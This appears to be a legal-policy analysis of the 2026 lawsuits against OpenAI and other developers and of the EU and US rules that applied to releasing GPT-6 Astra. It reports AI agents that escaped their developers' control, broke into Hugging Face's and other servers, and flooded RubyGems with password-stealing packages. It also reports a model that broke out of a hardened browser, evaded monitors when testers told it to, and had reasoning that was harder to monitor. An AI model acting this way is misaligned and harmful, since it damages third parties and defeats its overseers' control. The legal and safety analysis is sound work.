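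The state then has to show that the interference was substantial. The known harm so far is mostly investigation and clean-up, so the state relies heavily on possible future harm. A judge who counts only past harm might not find the interference substantial.

Finally, a judge has to weigh harm against social value, and the result depends on which harms and benefits are counted. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Even according to the complaint, AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and help defend against cyberattacks. A judge who counts all these benefits might find a few break-ins with little lasting damage tolerable.

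But the state is asking the judge to weigh *unsafe* testing, not the whole industry, and the only social value of leaving out a safeguard is the time and money the company saved. OpenAI will probably describe the conduct as measuring how well a model can hack before anyone releases it. Such testing has real value, so the judge would have to decide which safeguards OpenAI had to leave out to run the test.

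### The remedies, and OpenAI's reply

California is asking for injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties. IBTimes UK reports that the penalties would be $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour.

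The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The penalties were so large because the trial judge had counted each deceptive communication separately. For the incidents, though, the injunction matters far more than the penalties.

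OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He told CBS News that this had been an "extensive and transparent effort" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The California Attorney General's Office disputes that OpenAI has been transparent. At the end of September, it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had formally demanded information from the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

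Pusateri's other point, that every major laboratory has the same problem, is a weak defence, because other companies' violations wouldn't excuse OpenAI's. But if nobody knows how to test such models without losing control of some of them, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were as good as anyone's. The state could reply that a developer who can't contain a test shouldn't run it, and could cite Judge Hand's view that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

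### The suit to stop five developers

The four nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents them.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

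- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Of the listed practices, only hacking closely resembles something that existing statutes prohibit. No specific rule forbids a company from developing artificial general intelligence, for example, so for most of the list the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that the practice is a nuisance or otherwise breaches a general duty.

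The nonprofits want a court order barring all five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A separate order would stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones by themselves. California, by contrast, wants OpenAI to test safely.

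Some of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from recent incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* mentions an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. But the plaintiffs rely mostly on statements by the companies' leaders. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a chance of about 25 per cent that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Elon Musk of SpaceX compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

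Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own words against it. These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of its size. Altman was talking about AI in general, before OpenAI existed. Amodei's figure is a personal estimate about the whole technology over many years, not a measurement of the risk from his company's next model. He also said there was a three in four chance that things would go well, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

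A less famous statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs. On 10 November, in documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Companies list even remote risks in such documents, so the warning doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. But it supports the argument that damages afterwards would be no remedy, because nobody could pay them.

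CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk voiced support this autumn for an industry-wide slowdown. But another lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny mentions, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. A court order to slow down would at least avoid that problem, because the companies would be obeying a judge rather than making a deal with competitors.

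### Florida and the eight states

Other states have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells its users. Florida filed first, on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint makes ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children.

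In September, Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Pusateri replied that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The Associated Press reports that they also allege it gives dangerous medical advice. After those suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

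| Suit | Filed in 2026 | Order sought against future conduct | Status in mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | 1 June | No new models without outside oversight | Motion pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI | October | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | No ruling reported |
| Four nonprofits against five developers | 12 November | No models more capable than today's; no autonomous AI research into them | No ruling reported |
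| California against OpenAI | 16 November | Safe development and testing | No ruling reported |

In their suits, Florida and the eight states seek an order that doesn't match the harm very well. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, that is a reason to change the chatbot, but not obviously a reason to forbid self-improving models, which might be better or worse at talking to teenagers. A judge who found for the states could order OpenAI only to fix ChatGPT.

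### Lead paint and opioids

Nuisance law developed through cases about land and public spaces, such as those over blocked roads, polluted rivers and smoke. Courts have disagreed about whether it also covers products.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance: lead paint, which can damage children's brains, inside old houses. The companies, or firms they had taken over, had sold the paint decades before the federal government banned it from homes in 1978. They were liable because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing that it would poison children, not merely because they had made or sold a lawful product. The court ordered them to pay into a fund for removing the hazard, but only from houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence of such promotion afterwards. The companies settled in 2019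 for $305 million.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). It threw out a $465 million judgment over the company's marketing of opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law doesn't extend to making, marketing and selling lawful products. It reasoned that a product usually harms individuals and seldom interferes with a right the public shares. The court added that a manufacturer loses control of a product after selling it, but might stay liable forever under a nuisance theory. It thought the legislature should deal with the opioid crisis as a matter of policy.

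Most of the Oklahoma court's reasoning doesn't apply to *People v. OpenAI*. OpenAI had not sold the experimental agents to anyone. They were supposed to run under its control, and the company could have switched them off. The case looks more like the Trail smelter, which sent fumes over other people's land, than like the opioid litigation. The objection about shared rights remains, since California still has to explain why a hacked server is more than a private loss to its owner.

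The disagreement between the courts matters more in the suits by Florida and the eight states, which concern a product that people chose to use. It would also matter to the developer from the first section, whose model can talk patients out of their treatment. After the release, a California judge following the lead paint case would ask whether the developer had promoted the model for that use, knowing the danger. An Oklahoma judge would probably dismiss the nuisance claim and leave the families to sue for negligence.

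### Forbidding harm that has not happened

In the lead paint case, the toxic paint was already on the walls. California courts generally require a plaintiff who wants to prevent future harm to show a reasonable probability, not just a fear, that a wrong will happen or happen again. A private plaintiff usually also has to show that money would not make up for the harm.

California has the easier task because it can point to dozens of past failures by the same company. OpenAI's best answer is that it has since changed its practices. Judges are wary of reforms made after a defendant is caught, because the defendant could reverse them once the case ends. But a lasting change can make an injunction unnecessary.

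The nonprofits fear a catastrophe that has never happened. Their closest precedent may be *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), in which the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a toxic waste dump and remove the waste. The dump had state permits and had not yet poisoned anyone, but it lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals out. The majority ruled against the company because it considered serious harm highly probable.

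Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but proposed a different test, under which a court would require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is worse. He warned that otherwise a business could keep risking a catastrophe until it was almost certain. Suppose one factory has a 90 per cent chance of fouling a well, and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. The second is more dangerous, but the majority's test would clearly let a court stop only the first. Ryan's test might let it stop both.

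Under Ryan's test the nonprofits have a serious argument, since even a small chance of what they fear would be intolerable. They would still need to show how much of the danger comes from these companies' next models and how much of it the order would remove. Removing the waste in Illinois removed the danger, but if five American companies stop, developers elsewhere can continue, and the risk may fall only a little. The order would also delay any benefits of the next models, such as new medicines. As with negligence, the outcome depends largely on a probability that nobody can measure.

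The order would also be hard to word clearly. A court can punish a company for contempt if it disobeys an injunction, so the company has to be able to tell what the order forbids. A new model might be better than the old one at mathematics and worse at hacking, and it is unclear whether that makes it "more capable". An order to test "safely" would be no clearer. California could ask for something more definite, such as a ban on running hacking tests on any network with a route to the internet.

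### Who may sue

Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. LASST, whose founder Tyler Whitmer is one of the lawyers in the new suit, made the same argument in September. The argument has the same weakness here, since dealing with such risks may be Irreplaceable's normal work.

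Under an older restriction in public nuisance law, a private person can usually sue only for a special injury, different from what everybody else suffers. A fisherman can sue over an oil spill that ruins his catch, but somebody who merely liked the beach can't. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii calls the release of ever more capable AI without adequate safety measures a public nuisance and asks for a pause until OpenAI adopts them. That plaintiff would normally have to show a special injury. The four nonprofits may avoid the requirement by presenting the nuisance as a business practice that breaks the Unfair Competition Law.

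The special-injury rule keeps courts from filling up with complaints about everything that annoys the public, but it also means that the more evenly a risk falls on everyone, the fewer private people can sue over it. A danger to all of humanity injures nobody specially, so the decision to sue is left largely to public officials.

### The federal test of unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces a federal ban on unfair business practices. Under its statute, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

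- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

The last condition resembles the weighing in nuisance law. The second is easier to meet for escaped agents than for chatbots, because nobody can avoid a break-in by an agent they have never heard of. An adult who dislikes a chatbot's advice can ignore it, though a child or a person with delusions may not be able to. The first condition may be hard to meet for the July attack, since the direct victim was a technology company. The FTC would have a better case if an agent had taken the personal data of people who used a hacked service.

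Courts have already applied this general test to technology that no specific rule covered. Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel chain Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole guests' payment details. When the FTC sued over the chain's weak security, Wyndham objected that the agency had never told companies what security it required. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case continue. The judges held that Wyndham had enough notice because it could have foreseen that the statute might cover what it did.

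Three years later, another appeals court limited what the FTC can order. The agency had told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data security programme. The judges set the order aside because it didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. The two decisions suggest that a general principle may be enough to judge a company's past conduct but too vague for an order about its future conduct. California's request for safe testing could meet the same objection, although a state court need not follow the federal ruling.

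Bot Mutiny notes that on 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over possible harm to consumers, though an investigation is not an accusation. On 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents.

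### Judges or legislators

The nonprofits argue that no other industry enjoys "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". The claim holds for medicines and airliners, which need official approval before sale. But legislatures created those systems and gave the work to agencies with scientists and inspectors. The comparison is a good argument for passing a statute, but a weaker argument for having a judge impose similar control without one.

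OpenAI has also publicly favored general standards. After Florida's September motion, Pusateri said he wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". He has a point about both fairness and effectiveness, since an order against OpenAI alone could let its competitors get ahead. OpenAI's leaders have compared AI safety to car safety, which they attributed to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times. Legislatures were responsible for much of that progress, although lawsuits over dangerous cars also helped.

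The argument for court involvement is that nobody else has acted. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. The White House accord that several developers signed in September asks for outside safety checks but, according to EconoTimes, sets no mandatory timeline or sanction. Democrats have since won control of Congress and say they want regulation, but the president could veto a bill. Until there is a statute, if courts refuse to hear these cases, the companies decide for themselves how much risk other people must bear.

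Courts often handle suits like California's, in which a judge would hear evidence about one company's past conduct, decide whether it was careless or deceptive, and perhaps order specific changes. The nonprofits' suit would require much more. HeadTopics reports that the nonprofits want a halt until safety measures catch up, so the judge would also have to decide when that had happened. Each time one of the five companies wanted to build a better model, it would have to persuade the court that the model was safe. A court has no inspectors for that work, which is partly why Megarry left the supervision of telephone tapping to Parliament.

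## Releasing GPT-6 Astra: which laws applied before any harm

The lawsuits of 2026 came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's computers or its chatbot had allegedly hurt someone. Regulators would rather act before such harm occurs. GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether they can, because OpenAI warned in August 2026 that the model might be unusually dangerous and released it 27 days later. No EU or US law required OpenAI to ask for permission, but EU law required it to assess and reduce the risks, and California law required it to follow its own published safety policy.

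### From warning to release

OpenAI grades its models' most dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The top grade in cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this grade if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

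The main dates were:

- *7 August:* OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.
- *1 September:* it confirmed the grade, the first time it had given it to any model, and judged its safeguards good enough for release.
- *3 September:* it released Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first, with paying users and software developers to follow "in the coming days".

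OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives strong evidence for the grade. It describes how the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. In another test, meant to involve only known flaws, the model found and used two that nobody had reported.

OpenAI distinguishes *misuse*, in which a criminal uses Astra to attack somebody, from *unauthorised action*, in which Astra attacks somebody without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did in July. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more often. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts built to trick it into giving forbidden help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. About one in twelve of these prompts got past Astra, though other filters might have caught them. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI set traps modelled on the July breach. Astra never tried to attack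 the surrounding systems in these tests, while Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of them.

OpenAI also held back the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and not all the results were reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI also decided, on 3 September, whether the overall risk was acceptable.

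### The European duty to reduce "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of models "with systemic risk". According to Steptoe, a law firm, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, so Astra almost certainly qualifies.

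The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives these developers four duties:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its computers against cyberattack.

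The act defines a systemic risk mainly by its effects, and Article 55 doesn't list dangerous capabilities. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. OpenAI therefore couldn't argue that Article 55 didn't apply just because the act doesn't mention browser exploits.

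The developer from the first section, whose model can talk patients out of their treatment, would also have more duties in Europe than under SB 53. Article 55 would at least require the developer to assess whether the model threatened public health on a large enough scale, and to reduce the risk if it did.

Article 55 is thus a general principle that, unlike negligence law, applies before anyone is hurt. But it is vague, because "assess and mitigate" doesn't specify how much risk a company may leave in place.

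### How the code of practice fills in the duty

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These cover both dangers that OpenAI saw in Astra, because misuse counts as cyber offence and unauthorised action as a possible loss of control. The company must also look for systemic risks that aren't on the list.

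For Astra, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Write a scenario, such as a criminal gang using Astra to shut down a hospital's network.
2. Test the model, including with open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the result with risk levels that the company has defined in advance, leaving a margin for mistakes.
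4. If the risk is too high, add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and repeat the assessment.

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Because this covers development, a company can't wait until launch to decide whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's pause on 7 August fits the commitment, though OpenAI attributed it to its own framework.

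The code also requires a company's levels for each of the four named risks to include at least one that the model has not reached. This is awkward in Astra's case because the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had no level above Critical. A company whose model has reached the top level has to add a higher one, or it cannot say when the next version would be too dangerous.

By the time of release, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and has already received a shorter version. The report must cover changes that affect whether safeguards work. One of the code's examples is a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read, so OpenAI would have had to tell the AI Office about Astra's reduced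 monitorability even if it had preferred not to publish it.

But the AI Office receives this report and doesn't have to approve it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code went far beyond industry practice, which seems right about the process. But on the central question of how much risk is acceptable, the company still decides and is then expected to justify its decision.

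### What the Commission could have done

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but according to the artificialintelligenceact.eu *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. OpenAI published its first warning about Astra five days later.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the strongest of these powers. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to comply with some of its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers commitments, it can make them binding and close the matter.

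If a company ignores a "request" under this article, the act allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Assuming that OpenAI offered Astra in Europe, the Commission could in principle have moved to stop it quickly after the release, but would have struggled to act before. OpenAI didn't confirm the Critical grade until two days before launch, and its report wasn't due until launch. The Commission would probably also have needed time to do its own evaluation to justify anything drastic.

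The Commission would also have had to satisfy the European proportionality test, which protects companies against unnecessary orders. Because OpenAI had already restricted access to the most dangerous cyber features, the Commission could have justified a complete withdrawal only by showing that this milder measure wasn't enough. The label "Critical" alone would not have shown that, but evidence that ordinary users could get around the restriction might have.

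### Incidents that may go unreported

To judge a model like Astra, the AI Office needs to know how earlier models misbehaved. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that developers may not have to report this to the Office.

The problem starts with the definition of a "serious incident". The act's drafters wrote it for finished AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and didn't adapt it when they added rules on general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

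- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property is the only category that comes close to covering the attack on Hugging Face, but "property" in this part of the act seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, an attack by 700 agents on a company's servers need not count as a reportable incident.

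The Commission noticed this problem, and its guidelines also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code gives signatories five days to report one. But neither document binds a court, and the guidelines' wording could refer mainly to attacks on a model. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the wording must also cover attacks by a model, because the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment.

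Another difficulty is that the act mainly covers models on the EU market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on that market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, had been released by OpenAI on 9 July. This gave the AI Office a much stronger claim to a report than it would have had if only the research model had been involved. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the act to some internal uses, such as processes essential to providing a product or service to others, but a hacking exercise may not qualify.

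OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. It hasn't said whether it reported the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. The Institute for Law & AI suspects the unclear rules are part of the reason. That is plausible, though a company can have other reasons for staying quiet.

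Astra was itself an internal model until 3 September. If it had broken into a hospital's server in Lyon during testing in August, OpenAI might have argued that it had no duty to tell the AI Office. (Some scholars answer that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait.)

The Institute for Law & AI wants the Commission to state that attacks by a model, including some near misses, count, and to cover internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. It also suggests protecting companies that report from sanctions, as aviation authorities do. Such protection makes sense where the main problem is that nobody outside the company knows what happened, and it needn't stop a victim from claiming compensation.

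### California's two answers

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have given California a law much closer to Article 55. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm.

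Under SB 1047, OpenAI would still have made the first decision about releasing Astra. But the attorney general could have gone to court before anyone was hurt if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. As in a negligence case, but without an injury, the court would have had to decide whether refusing 91.5 per cent of those prompts, together with the other safeguards, was reasonable care for a model this capable.

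Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. His point about size is a fair criticism of the threshold but a weaker objection to the duty of care, which could have applied to smaller models as well.

SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, has no duty of care, but it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as a voluntary policy, and a Californian court can now penalise the company for not following a framework it has published under the act. OpenAI says a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". If the company had released Astra without them, the attorney general could have sued even if nobody had been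 harmed.

Such a suit would be hard to win because, under its own test, OpenAI decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

SB 53's list of dangers only partly fits Astra. It includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human supervision, which covers an attack Astra carries out without authorisation. It probably also covers an attack in which a criminal gives Astra a broad goal and leaves it unsupervised, but probably not one in which the criminal directs every step, even though the victim may suffer just as much.

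SB 53 has a reporting gap similar to Europe's. The Institute for Law & AI counts four kinds of incident that developers must report, and three of them require physical harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the developer judges that the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. A foreign government could steal a model's weights without triggering a report if nobody was hurt. After the July breach, a state executive order called for recommendations to widen the definition of a reportable incident. The institute would require developers to report observable events, such as an escape from controls, whether or not harm follows.

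New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed the prohibition.

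| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; don't release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a framework, follow it and report on new models | Much the same as SB 53 |
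| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

On 3 September 2026, then, SB 53 was the only one of these laws that bound OpenAI.

### Washington's accord, and its attempts to override the states

No federal statute required OpenAI to get a licence for Astra or to send anyone a risk assessment. The company said in August that it would work with government agencies to test the model, but it was free not to.

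On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce the accord directly, but like other voluntary standards, it might matter in a lawsuit as evidence of what careful developers do.

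The federal government can also use its power as a customer. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The statute the Pentagon relied on covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a federal appeals court upheld the decision without requiring bad intent, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The case shows how far officials can stretch a broad phrase in an old statute. But this statute governs what the government buys, so it couldn't have kept Astra from other customers.

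The federal government has put more effort into blocking state AI laws than into passing its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some federal funding at risk for states that had them. An executive order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and as of mid-November 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety.

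The case for overriding state AI laws is that companies sell AI nationally and shouldn't need lawyers for fifty sets of rules. AI Frontiers makes this argument and adds that small companies would suffer most. The argument is less convincing for frontier safety laws than for AI law as a whole, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on large companies, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. A broad override would still remove both laws, along with Illinois' SB 315.

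It would not necessarily override the general principles. The House's version made an exception for generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Under that version, California would probably have lost the power to enforce a law like SB 53 but could still have sued under its older laws on nuisance and unfair competition. Companies that find SB 53's duty to publish a framework burdensome might not prefer being subject to those older laws alone.

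### Does obeying the rule protect the company?

Suppose OpenAI did everything that SB 53 requires, and a gang then used Astra to shut down a hospital. If the injured patients sued for negligence, evidence that OpenAI had obeyed the law would help its defense. But American courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum, so a jury could still find that OpenAI had been careless.

SB 53 provides that its duties are in addition to those under other laws. The defences in California's nuisance and unfair competition laws wouldn't help OpenAI either. They protect conduct that a statute clearly permits, and SB 53 doesn't permit the release of a dangerous model but only requires paperwork about it and compliance with that paperwork.

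Courts sometimes accept compliance with regulations as enough to avoid liability. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a baby suffered severe brain damage after his mother gave him aspirin. The packet's warning was only in English, which she couldn't read, but federal rules required no other language. The California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that lawmakers and regulators had considered when to require warnings in other languages and were better placed than a jury to decide.

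A federal statute can bar a lawsuit altogether. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had burst in his artery. Congress had forbidden states to add their own requirements for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this barred his claim because regulators had approved that particular device after a rigorous review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after a drug injection keep her damages, even though regulators had approved the drug's label. Congress had not enacted a similar prohibition for drugs.

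In both *Ramirez* and *Riegel*, officials had examined the question the plaintiff wanted a jury to decide. No official had decided that Astra was safe enough to release, so a court would have little to defer to. A European court would also have little to defer to. According to the code's introduction, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance even with the AI Act, so it can hardly settle a claim for damages under another law.

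### A shield in return for oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes a way for a legislature to create the missing examination. The government would authorise several private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join and passed would be protected from tort liability, which includes liability for negligence, when customers misuse their models.

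Ball thinks government is too slow to write good rules for frontier AI. He points out that thresholds based on training compute would have missed early "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at a later stage. He favors supervising the whole company, including the models it uses only internally. The Institute for Law & AI reaches a similar conclusion about incident reports in California. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from public data whether the research model behind the July attack was large enough for SB 53 to cover it.

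Private bodies could compete to find better methods. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who risk breaking competition law if they exchange it directly. Joining is voluntary, so the system has to offer companies something better than ordinary liability.

The protection would be narrower than "liability shield" suggests. If a gang used Astra against the hospital, a certified OpenAI would be protected from the patients' negligence suit. The shield shouldn't apply if Astra attacked the hospital without being asked, because nobody would have misused it. Ball's proposal also would not change consumer protection law, so a suit like California's, which concerns OpenAI's own testing and statements, could probably go ahead.

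The argument for the trade is serious. The patients would give up a claim they might have lost anyway, since courts haven't settled how far a developer is liable for what its users do. In return, somebody outside the company would have checked the model's safeguards before the attack. AI Frontiers adds that judges without technical expertise could otherwise shape AI development in ways nobody intended.

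California considered a similar bill, SB 813, in 2025. The main objection to it, and to Ball's version, is that a certified company has less reason to do anything its certificate doesn't require. Suppose a developer discovers a new way for criminals to misuse its model, and a $2 million fix would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A careful developer would make the fix if it risked having to pay for that harm. If its certificate shields it from liability, it saves $2 million by waiting until the certifier learns of the problem, which will nearly always be after the developer does.

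Ball would answer that the heightened standard should require developers to look for new dangers and fix them. The standard's effect would then depend heavily on how strict the certifiers are, and they would be competing for business from the companies they check. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying for the ratings. Ball foresees a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, with the government overseeing the certifiers. But to tell a good certifier from a lax one, the government would need much of the expertise that he thinks it lacks. AI Frontiers, though wary of leaving AI to the courts, warns that there are too few qualified auditors and that companies may produce paperwork instead of improving safety.

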